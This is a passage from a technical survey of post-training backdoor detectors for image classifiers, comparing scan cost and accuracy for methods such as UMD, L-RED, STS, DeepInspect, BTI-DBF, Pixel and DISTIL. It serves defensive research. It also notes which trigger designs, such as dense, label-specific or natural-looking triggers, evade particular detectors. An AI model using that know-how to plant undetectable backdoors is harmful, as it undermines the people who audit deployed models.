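The last column measures the work better. Once a scanner has stamped one trigger onto the images of one source class, the model's predictions on those images give the trigger's transferability to all pairs with that source. These forward passes need no gradients, but a large N still requires a great many of them. With 1,000 classes and ten images per class, a GPU that processed 1,000 images per second (an assumed speed) would need almost four months.

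On one GPU, a scan took Xiang and colleagues about 0.3 hours on CIFAR-10 (12 seconds per pair), 2.5 hours on the traffic signs (5 seconds per pair) and 4.3 hours on Imagenette (172 seconds per pair). Imagenette has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10, but its images have 49 times as many pixels. At 172 seconds per pair, a scan of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than five years, not including the comparisons that follow.

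UMD does not shorten the inversions or the comparisons. Xiang and colleagues suggest speeding up the inversions with K-Arm's warm-up or a weighted search from an earlier detector called L-RED, but they tested neither. K-Arm saves time by leaving most triggers unfinished, which suits UMD poorly because UMD needs a working trigger from each pair to measure transferability and final trigger sizes from the clean pairs as a baseline.

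### L-RED and the earlier pairwise detectors

Xiang had worked on pairwise scanning before UMD. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a detector that looks for the smallest change that, when the same change is added to every image of one class, makes the classifier assign most of them to another. It repeats this for all N(N − 1) class pairs and tests whether any of the changes is unusually small. This detector targets faint changes spread over the image, while a second one handles visible patches. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), the second detector optimizes a pattern in image regions of increasing size, so it needs several optimizations per pair.

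Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, reduced the number of searches from N(N − 1) to N. L-RED runs one search per target label on images from all the other classes, as a universal scan does, but it also learns how much weight to give each source class. The search goes as follows:

1. Give all source classes the same weight and start with no change to the images.
2. Adjust the pattern by one small step so that more of the weighted images go to the target label.
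3. Measure the success rate q for each source class, and the weighted average Q over all of them.
4. Stop if Q has reached 90%. Otherwise, set each class's new weight in proportion to exp(q/τ), where τ = −log Q, and return to step 2.

The quantity τ controls how strongly the search favours the classes on which the pattern works best. Suppose one source class has a success rate 50 percentage points above another's. It gets 1.2 times the other's weight when Q is 10%, and 9.4 times when Q is 80%. The search therefore shifts weight to the likely source classes gradually. If it put all the weight on the leading class from the start, it could settle on a clean class that happened to have the highest success rate early on.

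The L-RED paper compares its method with the pairwise detector and with a search that keeps all the weights equal. The experiments used 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, with one, three or nine source classes, and ten clean models.

| Method | Clean images per class | Backdoors found (of 60) | Clean models passed (of 10) | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 8 | 29 | 7 | 394 to 541 |
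| Equal weights | 8 | 37 | 10 | similar to L-RED |
| L-RED | 8 | 60 | 10 | 482 to 636 |
| L-RED | 2 | 56 | 9 | 129 to 169 |

With eight images per class, L-RED was no faster than the pairwise detector, despite running a ninth as many searches. Its ten searches use 72 images each and the 90 pairwise searches use eight each, so both detectors process 720 images when every search takes one step. L-RED saves time by needing fewer images per class. It pools images from all the source classes, so two per class are enough for a reliable search.

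This advantage should grow with N, because the pool also grows with N. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, L-RED used one image per class and took less than three hours, while Xiang and colleagues say the pairwise detector needs several days. L-RED correctly classified both models in that test, one backdoored and one clean.

L-RED's final test assumes a single target label. It leaves out the label with the smallest pattern and uses all the others to estimate what is normal, so a second target label would distort the estimate. UMD could perhaps use only L-RED's search, which would give it N patterns instead of N(N − 1), each with its likely source classes. This would also reduce the number of comparisons, but it is unclear whether enough clean pairs would remain for the size test.

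### A fixed threshold for each class

Tests that compare labels fail when a model has only two classes, because there is no group of ordinary labels to compare with. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) avoids the comparison by calculating a number for each possible target label and reporting a backdoor if any of these numbers exceeds one half.

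The number is called expected transferability (ET), and it measures transfer between images, not between pairs of classes. For each clean image outside the target class, the scanner finds the smallest change that makes the model assign that image to the target label. It then applies the same change to the other images and lists which ones also switch. It repeats the search from different random starts until four in a row add no new image to the list. ET is the average share of other images that switch.

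To see where one half comes from, take two random images. ET is the chance that the first image's change works on the second, and also the chance that the second's works on the first. Adding these two chances counts the case where both changes work twice and leaves out the case where neither works. Therefore

ET = 1/2 + 1/2 · (P(both work) − P(neither works))

In a clean model, the smallest change usually depends on the details of each image. If both changes work for 5% of image pairs and neither works for 80%, ET is 0.125. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger can be close to the smallest change for every image. If both changes work for 85% of pairs and neither works for 5%, ET is 0.9.

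The formula is exact, but it does not prove that every clean model stays below one half. A clean model does so only if cases where neither change works are more common than cases where both work. Xiang and colleagues support this condition with experiments but prove it only for a simplified linear classifier. Because ET is a share of images, the same threshold can apply to images of any resolution, which is an advantage over K-Arm's fixed trigger size.

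Like K-Arm's threshold, it lets a scan stop at the first hit, which a comparison across all labels does not. In a ten-class model with three targets, a scan in random order reaches a target after 2.75 labels on average, compared with 5.5 when there is only one. Having several targets makes this scan faster but an outlier test less reliable. The published algorithm still checks every label because it is meant to list all the targets.

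On two-class models from six data sets, the version for faint changes found all the target labels in 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of the 145 clean ones. The version for patches succeeded on 103 of 105 backdoored models but flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. Xiang and colleagues suspect these false alarms occur because some classes have a small common feature that acts as a trigger on many images, like the natural triggers that cause false alarms in other scanners. Most of the missed backdoors were missed because inversion did not recover the planted pattern.

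They also tested five-class models, with ten models for each row of the table below. The attacks were universal backdoors, each with its own trigger and target label.

| Models | Expected transferability | Original pairwise detector | Pairwise detector with the MAD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One backdoor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Two backdoors | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Clean | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

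Adding a second backdoor made both comparison tests fail on nearly every model, but the fixed threshold still worked on every one. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, the highest ET was at least 0.95 in each of three backdoored models and 0.27 in a clean one.

The multi-class version pools images from all the other classes, so it has the same weakness as a universal run. In a ten-class model with an all-to-all backdoor, each target has one source class among the other nine. Two random images both come from that class about 1% of the time, so the planted trigger adds very little to ET. To lift ET above one half by itself, the trigger would have to work on about 71% of the images. The test therefore suits models with several universal backdoors, while UMD suits models with a single trigger and many source-target pairs.

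Testing each pair separately would avoid this but would probably cause too many false alarms. If the test for each of the 45 unordered pairs of ten classes had the same false alarm rate as the two-class patch models, and the errors were independent, a clean model would pass all 45 tests only about 1% of the time. UMD reduces this risk by requiring the results for several pairs to agree.

Each ET calculation also needs many small searches. In the worst case, the number of optimization steps grows with the cube of N. Xiang and colleagues found that the searches usually settle much sooner, with fewer than 25 repeats for an image where the theoretical limit was 152. They also suggest using a random sample of images when N is large. With 1,000 labels, 20 images per label and the minimum of four repeats, a full scan would still take 80,000 searches. Each search handles a single image, so it needs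 much less computation than an ordinary inversion. Stopping early would avoid at most part of this work.

### When every class has its own trigger

UMD's attack model uses one trigger for all pairs. Recent attacks instead give every class its own trigger, so the attacker can choose any label when using the backdoor. *SFIBA* (2025) presents such an attack for an attacker who does not control training. The main difficulty is that the triggers interfere with each other if they are too similar. *FFCBA* (2025) does the same without changing any training labels, using triggers that share features with their target class.

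UMD can handle a few separate triggers by selecting several groups in turn. In ten models with three universal backdoors each, Xiang and colleagues selected five groups per model and found 28 of the 30 triggers, along with two false groups. But if every label has a universal trigger, all N(N − 1) pairs are backdoor pairs. The size test would have no clean pairs to compare a group with, so no group would appear unusual.

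The fixed ET threshold does not need clean labels, so it could still work if the inversion recovers the triggers. Recovering them may be hard for attacks like FFCBA, whose triggers resemble natural features of the target class. Reese and colleagues name such triggers as a weakness of inversion. They also mention models where several triggers lead to the same label. UMD could miss these even if every inversion succeeds, because two pairs with the same target might yield different triggers that do not transfer between the pairs.

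## Scalable Trojan Scanner: one search for all target labels

Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and UMD start every inversion from a suspected target label. The Scalable Trojan Scanner (STS), which Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, searches without one. A universal trigger sends all images to the same label, so STS looks for a small patch that makes the model's outputs alike on all images. It runs one search per model, and the label the model assigns to the stamped images is the suspected target.

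### The loss

In the notation of the first section, STS looks for the mask M and pattern P that minimise

Σ ‖F(x'ⱼ) − F(x'ₖ)‖₂ + α · ‖M‖₁

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images j and k. F(x') is the model's output for a stamped image, a list of N probabilities, and the double bars with the subscript 2 mean the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. The second term penalises opacity, as in Neural Cleanse.

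Like Neural Cleanse, STS has to limit the patch, because an opaque patch over the whole image would bring the first term to zero in any model. It therefore caps the patch's width and penalises its opacity. Harikumar and colleagues also considered trying every patch size from one pixel upwards. They expected this to be more accurate, but it would need a separate search for each size.

The loss compares outputs only with each other, so the clean images need no labels. This makes it practical to scan with many images. Using more images should also reduce false alarms, because a clean model is less likely to have a small patch that happens to produce similar outputs across thousands of images. In the experiments, the scanner had 30% of the data, far more than the handful of images per class in TrojAI.

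### The entropy score and its bound

After the search, STS stamps the recovered patch onto the images and counts the predicted labels. If pᵢ is the share of images that get label i, the score is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when all the images get the same label and log₂ N when they spread evenly over all N labels.

To turn this into a test, suppose the planted trigger fails on a share δ of the images. The other 1 − δ get the target label. The entropy is highest when the failures spread evenly over the remaining N − 1 labels, so that each gets δ/(N − 1). Therefore

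H ≤ −(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ/(N − 1))

With a failure rate of 1%, the first term is about 0.014. For 43 classes, the second term is 0.01 × log₂ 4,200, or about 0.120, so the bound, which is their sum, is 0.1347. STS reports a backdoor if the score is below the bound.

| Classes | Bound at 1% failure | Highest possible entropy | Scores of clean models | Scores of backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
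| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.1125 | 3.32 | 2.55 to 3.32 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 43 (traffic signs) | 0.1347 | 5.43 | 4.85 to 5.04 | 0 to 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 9.97 | – | – |

The first two bounds match the published ones, and the last row is calculated. The bound hardly rises with the number of classes, while the highest possible entropy triples between 10 and 1,000 classes. Like the expected transferability threshold, the bound doesn't depend on image resolution.

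The bound applies to the planted trigger, so it helps only if the search finds that trigger or an equally effective patch. It does not apply to clean models. To their surprise, Harikumar and colleagues found no patch that brought a clean model's loss close to zero, but this may not hold in larger networks. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe universal adversarial patches, which an attacker can compute to fool a clean model on many or all images. They call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor but add that it usually works less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

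A strict threshold gives some protection against flagging clean models. A patch that sends 90% of images to one label has an entropy of at least 0.47, so a clean model with such a patch would still pass. But so would a backdoored model whose trigger works 90% of the time. Allowing 10% failure to catch weaker triggers raises the threshold to 0.79 for ten classes and 1.01 for 43. Both are well below every clean score in the table, so the looser test would have made no errors in these experiments either.

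### The experiment

Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks on each of two data sets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The networks had two convolutional and two dense layers, and the clean ones reached only 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The triggers were squares of random colours, from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 pixels, on 32-by-32 images. A fifth of the triggers were slightly transparent. Training made each trigger work anywhere in the image, which probably makes it easier to find than one that works only in a certain corner.

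The comparison with Neural Cleanse uses the F1 score, which is 1.0 when a detector has no missed backdoors or false alarms and falls as either increases. STS scored 1.0 on both data sets, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.68 on the traffic signs and 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor but also flagged clean models. Its lowest anomaly index for any backdoored model was 11.64, far above the cutoff of 2. Its F1 score of 0.68 on the traffic-sign models implies that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean ones. Flagging every model would have scored 0.67. On CIFAR-10, it flagged about four clean models.

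The fixed cutoff explains part of this. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, a clean model with 43 labels would have at least one label beyond the cutoff about 63% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse mostly needed a better cutoff. The highest index of a clean model was 2.56 and the lowest of a backdoored one was 22.98, so any cutoff in between would have matched STS. STS has a real advantage on the traffic signs, where one clean model reached 23.30. The two ranges overlap there, so no cutoff would have separated them.

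STS often recovers a patch that differs from the attacker's. In a separate test on ten traffic-sign models with 2-by-2 triggers, Harikumar and colleagues ran the search from 50 random starts per model. The recovered patches usually fell into four to six clusters. Only some clusters resembled the planted trigger, but all the patches worked about equally well. This does not harm detection, because any of these patches brings the entropy close to zero.

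### Why the saving is 4.5-fold and not 43-fold

STS took about two hours to scan ten backdoored traffic-sign models, while Neural Cleanse took more than nine. This is about 12 minutes per model for STS and 54 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse ran 43 searches per model at about 75 seconds each, so the single STS search took nearly ten times as long as one Neural Cleanse search.

The pairwise comparisons should add very little computation, even though their number grows with the square of the number of images. A batch of 128 images (an assumed size) has 8,128 pairs, and comparing two outputs of 43 numbers each takes about 350,000 subtractions for the batch. Passing the same batch through even a small convolutional network typically takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. If the comparisons ever became too slow, squared distances would solve the problem, because their sum over all pairs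 is proportional to the sum of squared distances from the average output, which takes only one comparison per image.

More likely, the search needs more steps. An ordinary run pushes every image towards a named label from the start. In STS, the images pull the search towards different labels at first, and the optimization can mainly shrink the patch only after most of them settle on one label. This is a guess, because Harikumar and colleagues do not break the time down.

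If one STS search always took as long as ten ordinary runs, it would save no time on a ten-class model and would be about 100 times faster than a full scan with 1,000 classes. Shen and colleagues measured a larger speedup for K-Arm with its clean-image filter, which was almost 1,000 times faster than the full scan on universal ImageNet backdoors. Nobody has reported a comparable time for STS. Its largest test had 43 classes, and a patch that must bring 1,000 classes together may take longer to find.

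The experiment also used only one target label per data set, the stop sign for traffic signs and the horse for CIFAR-10. An optimizer that can settle on any label may end up at one that is easy to reach, so testing fifty models with the same target cannot show whether it would find a backdoor whose target is harder to reach.

### Why a label-specific trigger does not minimise the loss

The loss assumes that the trigger makes the model give every image the same prediction. Suppose a model has four classes, the scanner has ten images of each, and the model puts all its probability on one label for each image. The 40 images form 780 pairs. A pair with the same prediction adds nothing to the loss, and a pair with different predictions adds √2, or about 1.41.

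| Patch | Images per predicted label | Pairs that disagree | Loss without the penalty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 600 | 849 | 2 |
| Trigger that sends class 1 to 2 | 0, 20, 10, 10 | 500 | 707 | 1.5 |
| Trigger that sends every class to the next | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 600 | 849 | 2 |
| Universal trigger for label 2 | 0, 40, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label-specific trigger lowers the loss by only a sixth. With 43 classes, it lowers the loss by only 1/903, and the entropy falls from 5.43 to 5.38. Almost any patch that hides part of a sign would have as large an effect. The all-to-all trigger does not change the loss, because it changes the predicted labels but images whose labels differed before still have different labels.

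Scanning each source class separately would not fix this alone. Clean images of one class already get the same label, so the loss is close to zero before the search adds any patch. The loss would need another term that pushes the images away from their own class, and the scanner would need N searches instead of one, still far fewer than N(N − 1). Harikumar and colleagues did not try this approach, and they leave models with several target classes to future work.

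### DeepInspect: one generator for all labels

Another way to share work is to still look for a trigger for each label, but train a single network to produce them all. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a conditional generator, which takes random noise and a target label and outputs a pattern to add to an image. During training, DeepInspect picks a new target label at random each time, so what the generator learns about the model from one label can help with the others.

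The training loss has three parts. One rewards patterns that make the model give the chosen label, and another is meant to keep the altered image from looking different from an original. The last penalises the pattern's size, but only above a set limit. After training, the scanner compares the pattern sizes for all N labels with an outlier test much like the one in Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect needs no clean images, because it first reconstructs a substitute data set from the model's confidence scores.

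Chen and colleagues measured DeepInspect's scan time relative to Neural Cleanse. The last column below converts this into the number of single-label Neural Cleanse runs that would take as long as one DeepInspect scan.

| Classes | Speed relative to Neural Cleanse | Equivalent single-label runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (digits) | 1.7 times slower | 17 |
| 43 (traffic signs) | 1.2 times slower | 52 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 5.3 times faster | 189 |
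| 2,622 (faces) | 9.7 times faster | 270 |

Training the generator takes a lot of computation, so it is worthwhile only with many labels. The computation also increases with the size of the problem. Part of that increase probably comes from the larger images, which Chen and colleagues had to train an additional network to compress. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a follow-up that describes DeepInspect as "our previous work", states that DeepInspect's drawback is that its running time rises significantly for large models.

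Unlike STS, DeepInspect was tested on large label sets. It flagged the backdoored models and no clean ones in all five of its benchmarks, including one with 1,000 classes and two with 2,622. Each benchmark tested only one kind of trigger, so the results are weak evidence of how often DeepInspect would miss a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also tested a trigger that sends each digit image to a label picked at random from a set. DeepInspect detected it with three or five possible labels but not with seven, and Neural Cleanse missed all three cases. STS might find such a trigger and still judge the model clean. With three possible labels, the outputs could all become alike, each splitting the probability between those labels, but the predicted labels would still vary. If the predictions were evenly split, their entropy would be 1.58.

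For label-specific backdoors, the generator would need the source class as well as the target, which again gives N(N − 1) combinations. Chen and colleagues mention checking each pair as a possible extension but did not test it.

### BTI-DBF: separating the benign features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoid naming a label by starting from what the scanner already has, clean images with correct labels. Their method, BTI-DBF, works on the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the final classification layers. It has two steps:

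1. Learn a mask over the features. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and those it removes should lead to wrong answers. The first group counts as benign and the second as possible backdoor features.
2. Train a generator that alters images slightly. The altered image should keep the benign features of the original and change the others as much as possible.

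The suspected target is the label the model gives most often to the altered images. Neither step uses a target label, so the number of optimizations does not depend on N.

On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a third as long as the fastest of five other inversion methods. With 5% of the training images, BTI-DBF identified the correct target label in at least 94% of trials for every attack on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These trials used only backdoored models, so they don't measure the false alarm rate. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the team tested only backdoor removal, which cut attack success from over 96% to below 5%. Removal also worked on CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all backdoors, which the STS loss cannot detect.

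A re-test of BTI-DBF from the same year was much less favourable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, ran it on 20 CIFAR-10 models per attack and counted how many it flagged as backdoored. They were presenting a competing detector, but they also found and repaired a specific fault in BTI-DBF.

| Trigger | Right target named, original paper | Models flagged, re-test | Models flagged after the repair |
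|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100% | 25% | 90% |
| Faint pattern over the image (Blended) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 100% | 35% | 90% |
| Different for each image (IAD) | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The first step is at fault because nothing in its loss keeps the mask small, so the mask can keep nearly every feature. The removed part then gives wrong answers because it is almost empty, not because it contains the backdoor. For the small patch, the mask's values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, which brought the sum down to 2,259. The repaired version flagged no clean models of the network type in the table, but it flagged six of 20 clean models of a second type and three of 20 of a third.

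The first two columns of results measure different things, which may explain some of the gap. The right label can be the most common one among the altered images without being common enough for a detector to raise an alarm.

The re-test also suggests that running time may depend little on the number of labels. BTI-DBF doesn't loop over labels, yet it took 77 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 5,793 seconds on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, 75 times as long for 20 times as many classes. The likely causes are the larger images and the time needed to train the generator on them. BAN, which looks for changes to the network's weights that activate a backdoor and also doesn't loop over labels, took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,133 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

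Later tests give conflicting results about which triggers BTI-DBF can recover. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence without inversion, reports that BTI-DBF reproduced the small patch well on CIFAR-10 but not the faint blended pattern. The most recent test, in *Checkerboard* (2026), used a new attack with a dense trigger pattern over the whole image. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class ImageNet subset, the model's predictions for the altered images spread almost evenly over the classes, so no target label stood out. The suggested explanation is that such a trigger overlaps with the clean content everywhere, leaving BTI-DBF nothing to separate. However, Xu, Huang and colleagues had removed an older chessboard-pattern backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model almost completely, so a trigger that covers the whole image does not always defeat the method.

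## Pixel, DISTIL and CLIP-Inspector: keeping the full loop and changing each run

Pixel, DISTIL and CLIP-Inspector still run a search for every label or label pair, but they change how each search works. The number of runs therefore still grows with the number of classes.

### Pixel: inversion without a mask

Neural Cleanse multiplies a mask by a pattern and optimizes both. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern barely affects the image, so the optimizer gets little information about which colour would work there. Tao argues that this product creates many local optima, where the search gets stuck before it reaches the smallest trigger. The resulting trigger often includes hundreds of faint changes that look negligible but that it needs to work. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels to get planes classified as dogs and succeeded on 66% of images.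 Tao's method, usually called Pixel, changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%.

Pixel drops the mask and gives each colour value of each pixel two variables, b⁺ for brightening and b⁻ for darkening. The stamped image is

x' = clip(x + 255 · g(b⁺) − 255 · g(b⁻)), where g(b) = (tanh(b) + 1) / 2

The function g rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At b = −3, for example, the pixel changes by only about 0.6 brightness levels. Clip keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty that sums g(b/10) over all pixels for both sets of variables, using the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. This penalty replaces the mask's L1 norm.

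Each pixel needs two variables, one for each direction of change, because most pixels should end up unchanged. This puts "no change" on the flat part of both curves. A single variable for both directions would put it at the steepest point of the curve, where the optimizer could hardly settle. When Tao tried a single variable on the plane-to-dog pair, the search changed all 1,024 pixels.

The ImageNet example searches a clean model for a natural trigger that makes it classify pictures of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Each method had 50 turtle images for the search, and Tao then tested the triggers on new turtle images.

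| Method | Minutes | Pixels changed | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.02 | 26,583 | 28% |
| Pixel | 4.27 | 822 | 70% |

Counting pixels exaggerates the difference in trigger size as defined earlier, because a pixel that Neural Cleanse changes by 1% counts as much as one it replaces. But when Tao kept only the 822 strongest changes in the Neural Cleanse trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 22%, so Pixel's trigger was better at equal size too. Over eight ImageNet pairs, Pixel took 4.0 to 4.5 minutes and succeeded on an average of 62% of new images, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse.

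### What a run twice as fast does for a full scan

Scanning all 999,000 ImageNet pairs on one GPU would take about 17 years at 9.02 minutes per run, or about eight years at 4.27 minutes. Both are longer than the seven years estimated earlier from K-Arm's timings, partly because Tao gave every method a generous 1,000 epochs. Differences in stopping rules and hardware can therefore matter as much as the choice between these two methods.

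The gain is even smaller when measured by the number of classes a GPU can cover in a fixed time. In one day, a GPU could finish 159 pairs with Neural Cleanse, enough for a model with 13 classes, or 337 pairs with Pixel, enough for 18 classes.

Pixel's speedup would be more useful combined with K-Arm's. Suppose K-Arm's clean-image filter kept 4% of the ImageNet pairs and each remaining pair needed two warm-up rounds out of 50. The warm-up would take about ten days at Neural Cleanse's speed and just under five at Pixel's.

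Tao tested K-Arm with Pixel as its optimizer, leaving K-Arm's filter and scheduler unchanged. The test used 300 models from rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, half of them with polygon backdoors. Scans took 183 to 292 seconds per model with the original optimizer and 198 to 320 with Pixel, an increase of 8 to 10%. Accuracy was unchanged in round 2 and rose by one percentage point in round 3 and two in round 4. With 100 models per round, that is three more models classified correctly out of 300.

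The speed advantage may have disappeared because Pixel has two versions. The faster one replaces the tanh function in the stamping formula with a straight line clipped at the limits. Tao found that the faster version works for natural triggers in clean models, like the one in the turtle example, but that planted triggers need the smoother tanh version. The four-minute runs probably used the faster version, although Tao does not say so explicitly. A scanner cannot choose between the versions in advance because it does not know which pairs have a planted trigger.

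Pixel's smaller triggers may matter more than its speed. Tao ran Neural Cleanse and Pixel on four models with a WaNet backdoor, which warps the whole image slightly and has no compact trigger. The anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.74 with Neural Cleanse and between 2.25 and 3.15 with Pixel. The cutoff is 2, so only Pixel flagged the four models. Tao attributes this to the models having learned to react to simple features of the warping, such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. The test included no clean models, so it does not show how many false alarms Pixel would raise at the same cutoff.

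### DISTIL: generating a trigger with a diffusion model

Both Neural Cleanse and Pixel can produce patterns that look like noise and fool clean models as well as backdoored ones. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid these patterns by searching with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a realistic image. Because the generator has learned what images look like, it is less likely to produce arbitrary noise.

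For a source class s and a target label t, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with an image of pure random noise.
2. Remove some noise, then shift the image in the direction that raises log(f(t)/f(s)), where f(t) and f(s) are the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. Add a little fresh noise, so that patterns relying on exact pixel values do not survive.
3. Repeat this for 50 steps. If the classifier does not assign the finished pattern to t with high confidence, start again, up to five times.
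4. Add the pattern to images of class s and calculate the average of f(t) − f(s).

DISTIL does this for every source-target pair and reports a backdoor if the highest average is above a threshold. The test doesn't depend on trigger size, so the method can also look for triggers that cover the whole image. Mirzaei and colleagues call it "data-free" because steps 1 to 3 need no clean images, but step 4 needs some from each source class.

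Each run takes little compute because the search works on a single image instead of a batch, but looping over pairs still makes the total time grow quadratically with the number of classes. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore propose Fast DISTIL, which tests only one source class for each target label, so it needs N runs instead of N(N − 1). For each target, it picks the class whose average features just before the output layer are least similar to the target's.

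The table compares both versions with K-Arm on TrojAI models. Round 0 was a trial round, and the models in round 11 could have up to four triggers. The times come from the supplement to *DISTIL*.

| Round | Classes | DISTIL | Fast DISTIL | K-Arm | DISTIL, hours per model | Fast DISTIL, hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 83.1% | 78.0% | 91.3% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 82.9% | 79.1% | 90.0% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
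| 2 | 5 to 25 | 79.5% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5 to 25 | 78.4% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 15 to 44 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| 11 | up to 130 | 80.4% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 14.4 | 0.2 |

A five-class model has 20 pairs, so 0.06 hours is about 11 seconds per pair. At the same rate, the 14.4 hours in round 11 would cover about 4,800 pairs. A model with 70 classes has about that many, and 70 is a plausible average for a round with up to 130 classes. The time per run therefore seems to stay roughly constant, with nearly all of the increase coming from the number of pairs.

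If this held for 1,000 classes, a full scan would take about 125 days on one GPU, and Fast DISTIL would take about three hours. The full scan would take a twentieth of the seven-year estimate, a much larger speedup than Pixel's, but it would still be impractical. Mirzaei and colleagues also report results for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but they don't report scan times for it. At 11 seconds per pair, scanning its 39,800 pairs would take five days per model.

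### How far the DISTIL results can be trusted

In the ablation by Mirzaei and colleagues, Fast DISTIL scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than DISTIL in every round, although they claim that it saves this time without losing accuracy. It is unclear what the scores measure, because the main paper calls them accuracy while the supplement gives the same six averages for DISTIL as areas under the ROC curve.

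The full version of DISTIL did better than K-Arm in every round except 0, 1 and 3. Its lead of almost 19 points in round 11 is its strongest result, because those models had the most classes. The comparison is not entirely even, since Mirzaei and colleagues chose DISTIL's settings using TrojAI's training models. With fixed settings, DISTIL scored 78.0% in round 4, slightly below K-Arm, and 73.3% in round 11, still well ahead.

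The DISTIL paper gives no times for K-Arm. On the competition's server, K-Arm took 201 seconds per model in round 4, while the full version of DISTIL took over two hours on a different GPU. Fast DISTIL took about 250 seconds, which is much closer to K-Arm's time. It scored three points higher than K-Arm in round 4 and 14 points higher in round 11, but lower in the first four rounds of the table.

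DISTIL's advantage is larger on BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with many kinds of backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet models, DISTIL averaged 86% over 11 attacks, compared with 59% for K-Arm. Most of these attacks use faint or changing triggers, which K-Arm was not designed to find. But K-Arm also scored only 76% on CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary small patch, although it had detected every universal backdoor on CIFAR-10 in the UMD experiments. The models and thresholds differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but K-Arm may have been poorly tuned for this test. Pixel also did surprisingly badly in rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, scoring between 52 and 59%, below Neural Cleanse in every round.

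The diffusion model itself seems to help. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed it and optimized pixels directly, with the same access to clean images, accuracy in round 11 fell from 83.9% to 57.4%.

Fast DISTIL's choice of source class is harder to justify. If a planted trigger works only on stop signs, it should do nothing to the class that looks least like the target, unless that class is stop signs. In a 30-class model, a choice unrelated to the attack would pick the right source class one time in 29. Yet Fast DISTIL lost the least accuracy in round 4, where every backdoor was label-specific.

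One possible explanation is that DISTIL often detects a general bias towards the target label instead of the planted trigger. Its search starts from noise and uses no images from the source class, so that class may have little influence on the pattern it finds. In a separate test, DISTIL also identified the correct target label for only 72% of the backdoored traffic-sign models. A scanner can correctly flag a model as backdoored without finding the attacker's trigger or target label, but anyone trying to remove the backdoor would then be working on the wrong label.

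### Scheduling and screening for DISTIL

Nobody has reported testing DISTIL with K-Arm's scheduler or filter. The scheduler would be hard to use within a run, because the image is mostly noise until the last steps and there is no trigger size to track. Instead, the scheduler could treat each complete run as one pull. Runs on the same pair start from independent random noise, so their scores would be independent samples with a fixed average. The guarantees for 1-identification require such samples, which ordinary trigger inversion does not provide.

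However, this would not shorten the scan much, because a scheduler could only decide which pairs get repeat attempts. Every pair would still need at least one complete attempt, and the 125-day estimate already assumes few repeats.

Screening could save far more time. If K-Arm's filter kept 4% of the pairs, a scan of 1,000 classes would take five days instead of 125. The filter needs clean images from each source class, but DISTIL already uses those to score its patterns.

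K-Arm's filter would not combine well with Fast DISTIL, because the two select opposite kinds of pairs. K-Arm keeps a pair if the target already scores high on clean images of the source class. Fast DISTIL picks the source class furthest from the target, where that score is likely to be low. A scanner that applied both rules might have hardly any pairs left.

### CLIP-Inspector: one short run per label

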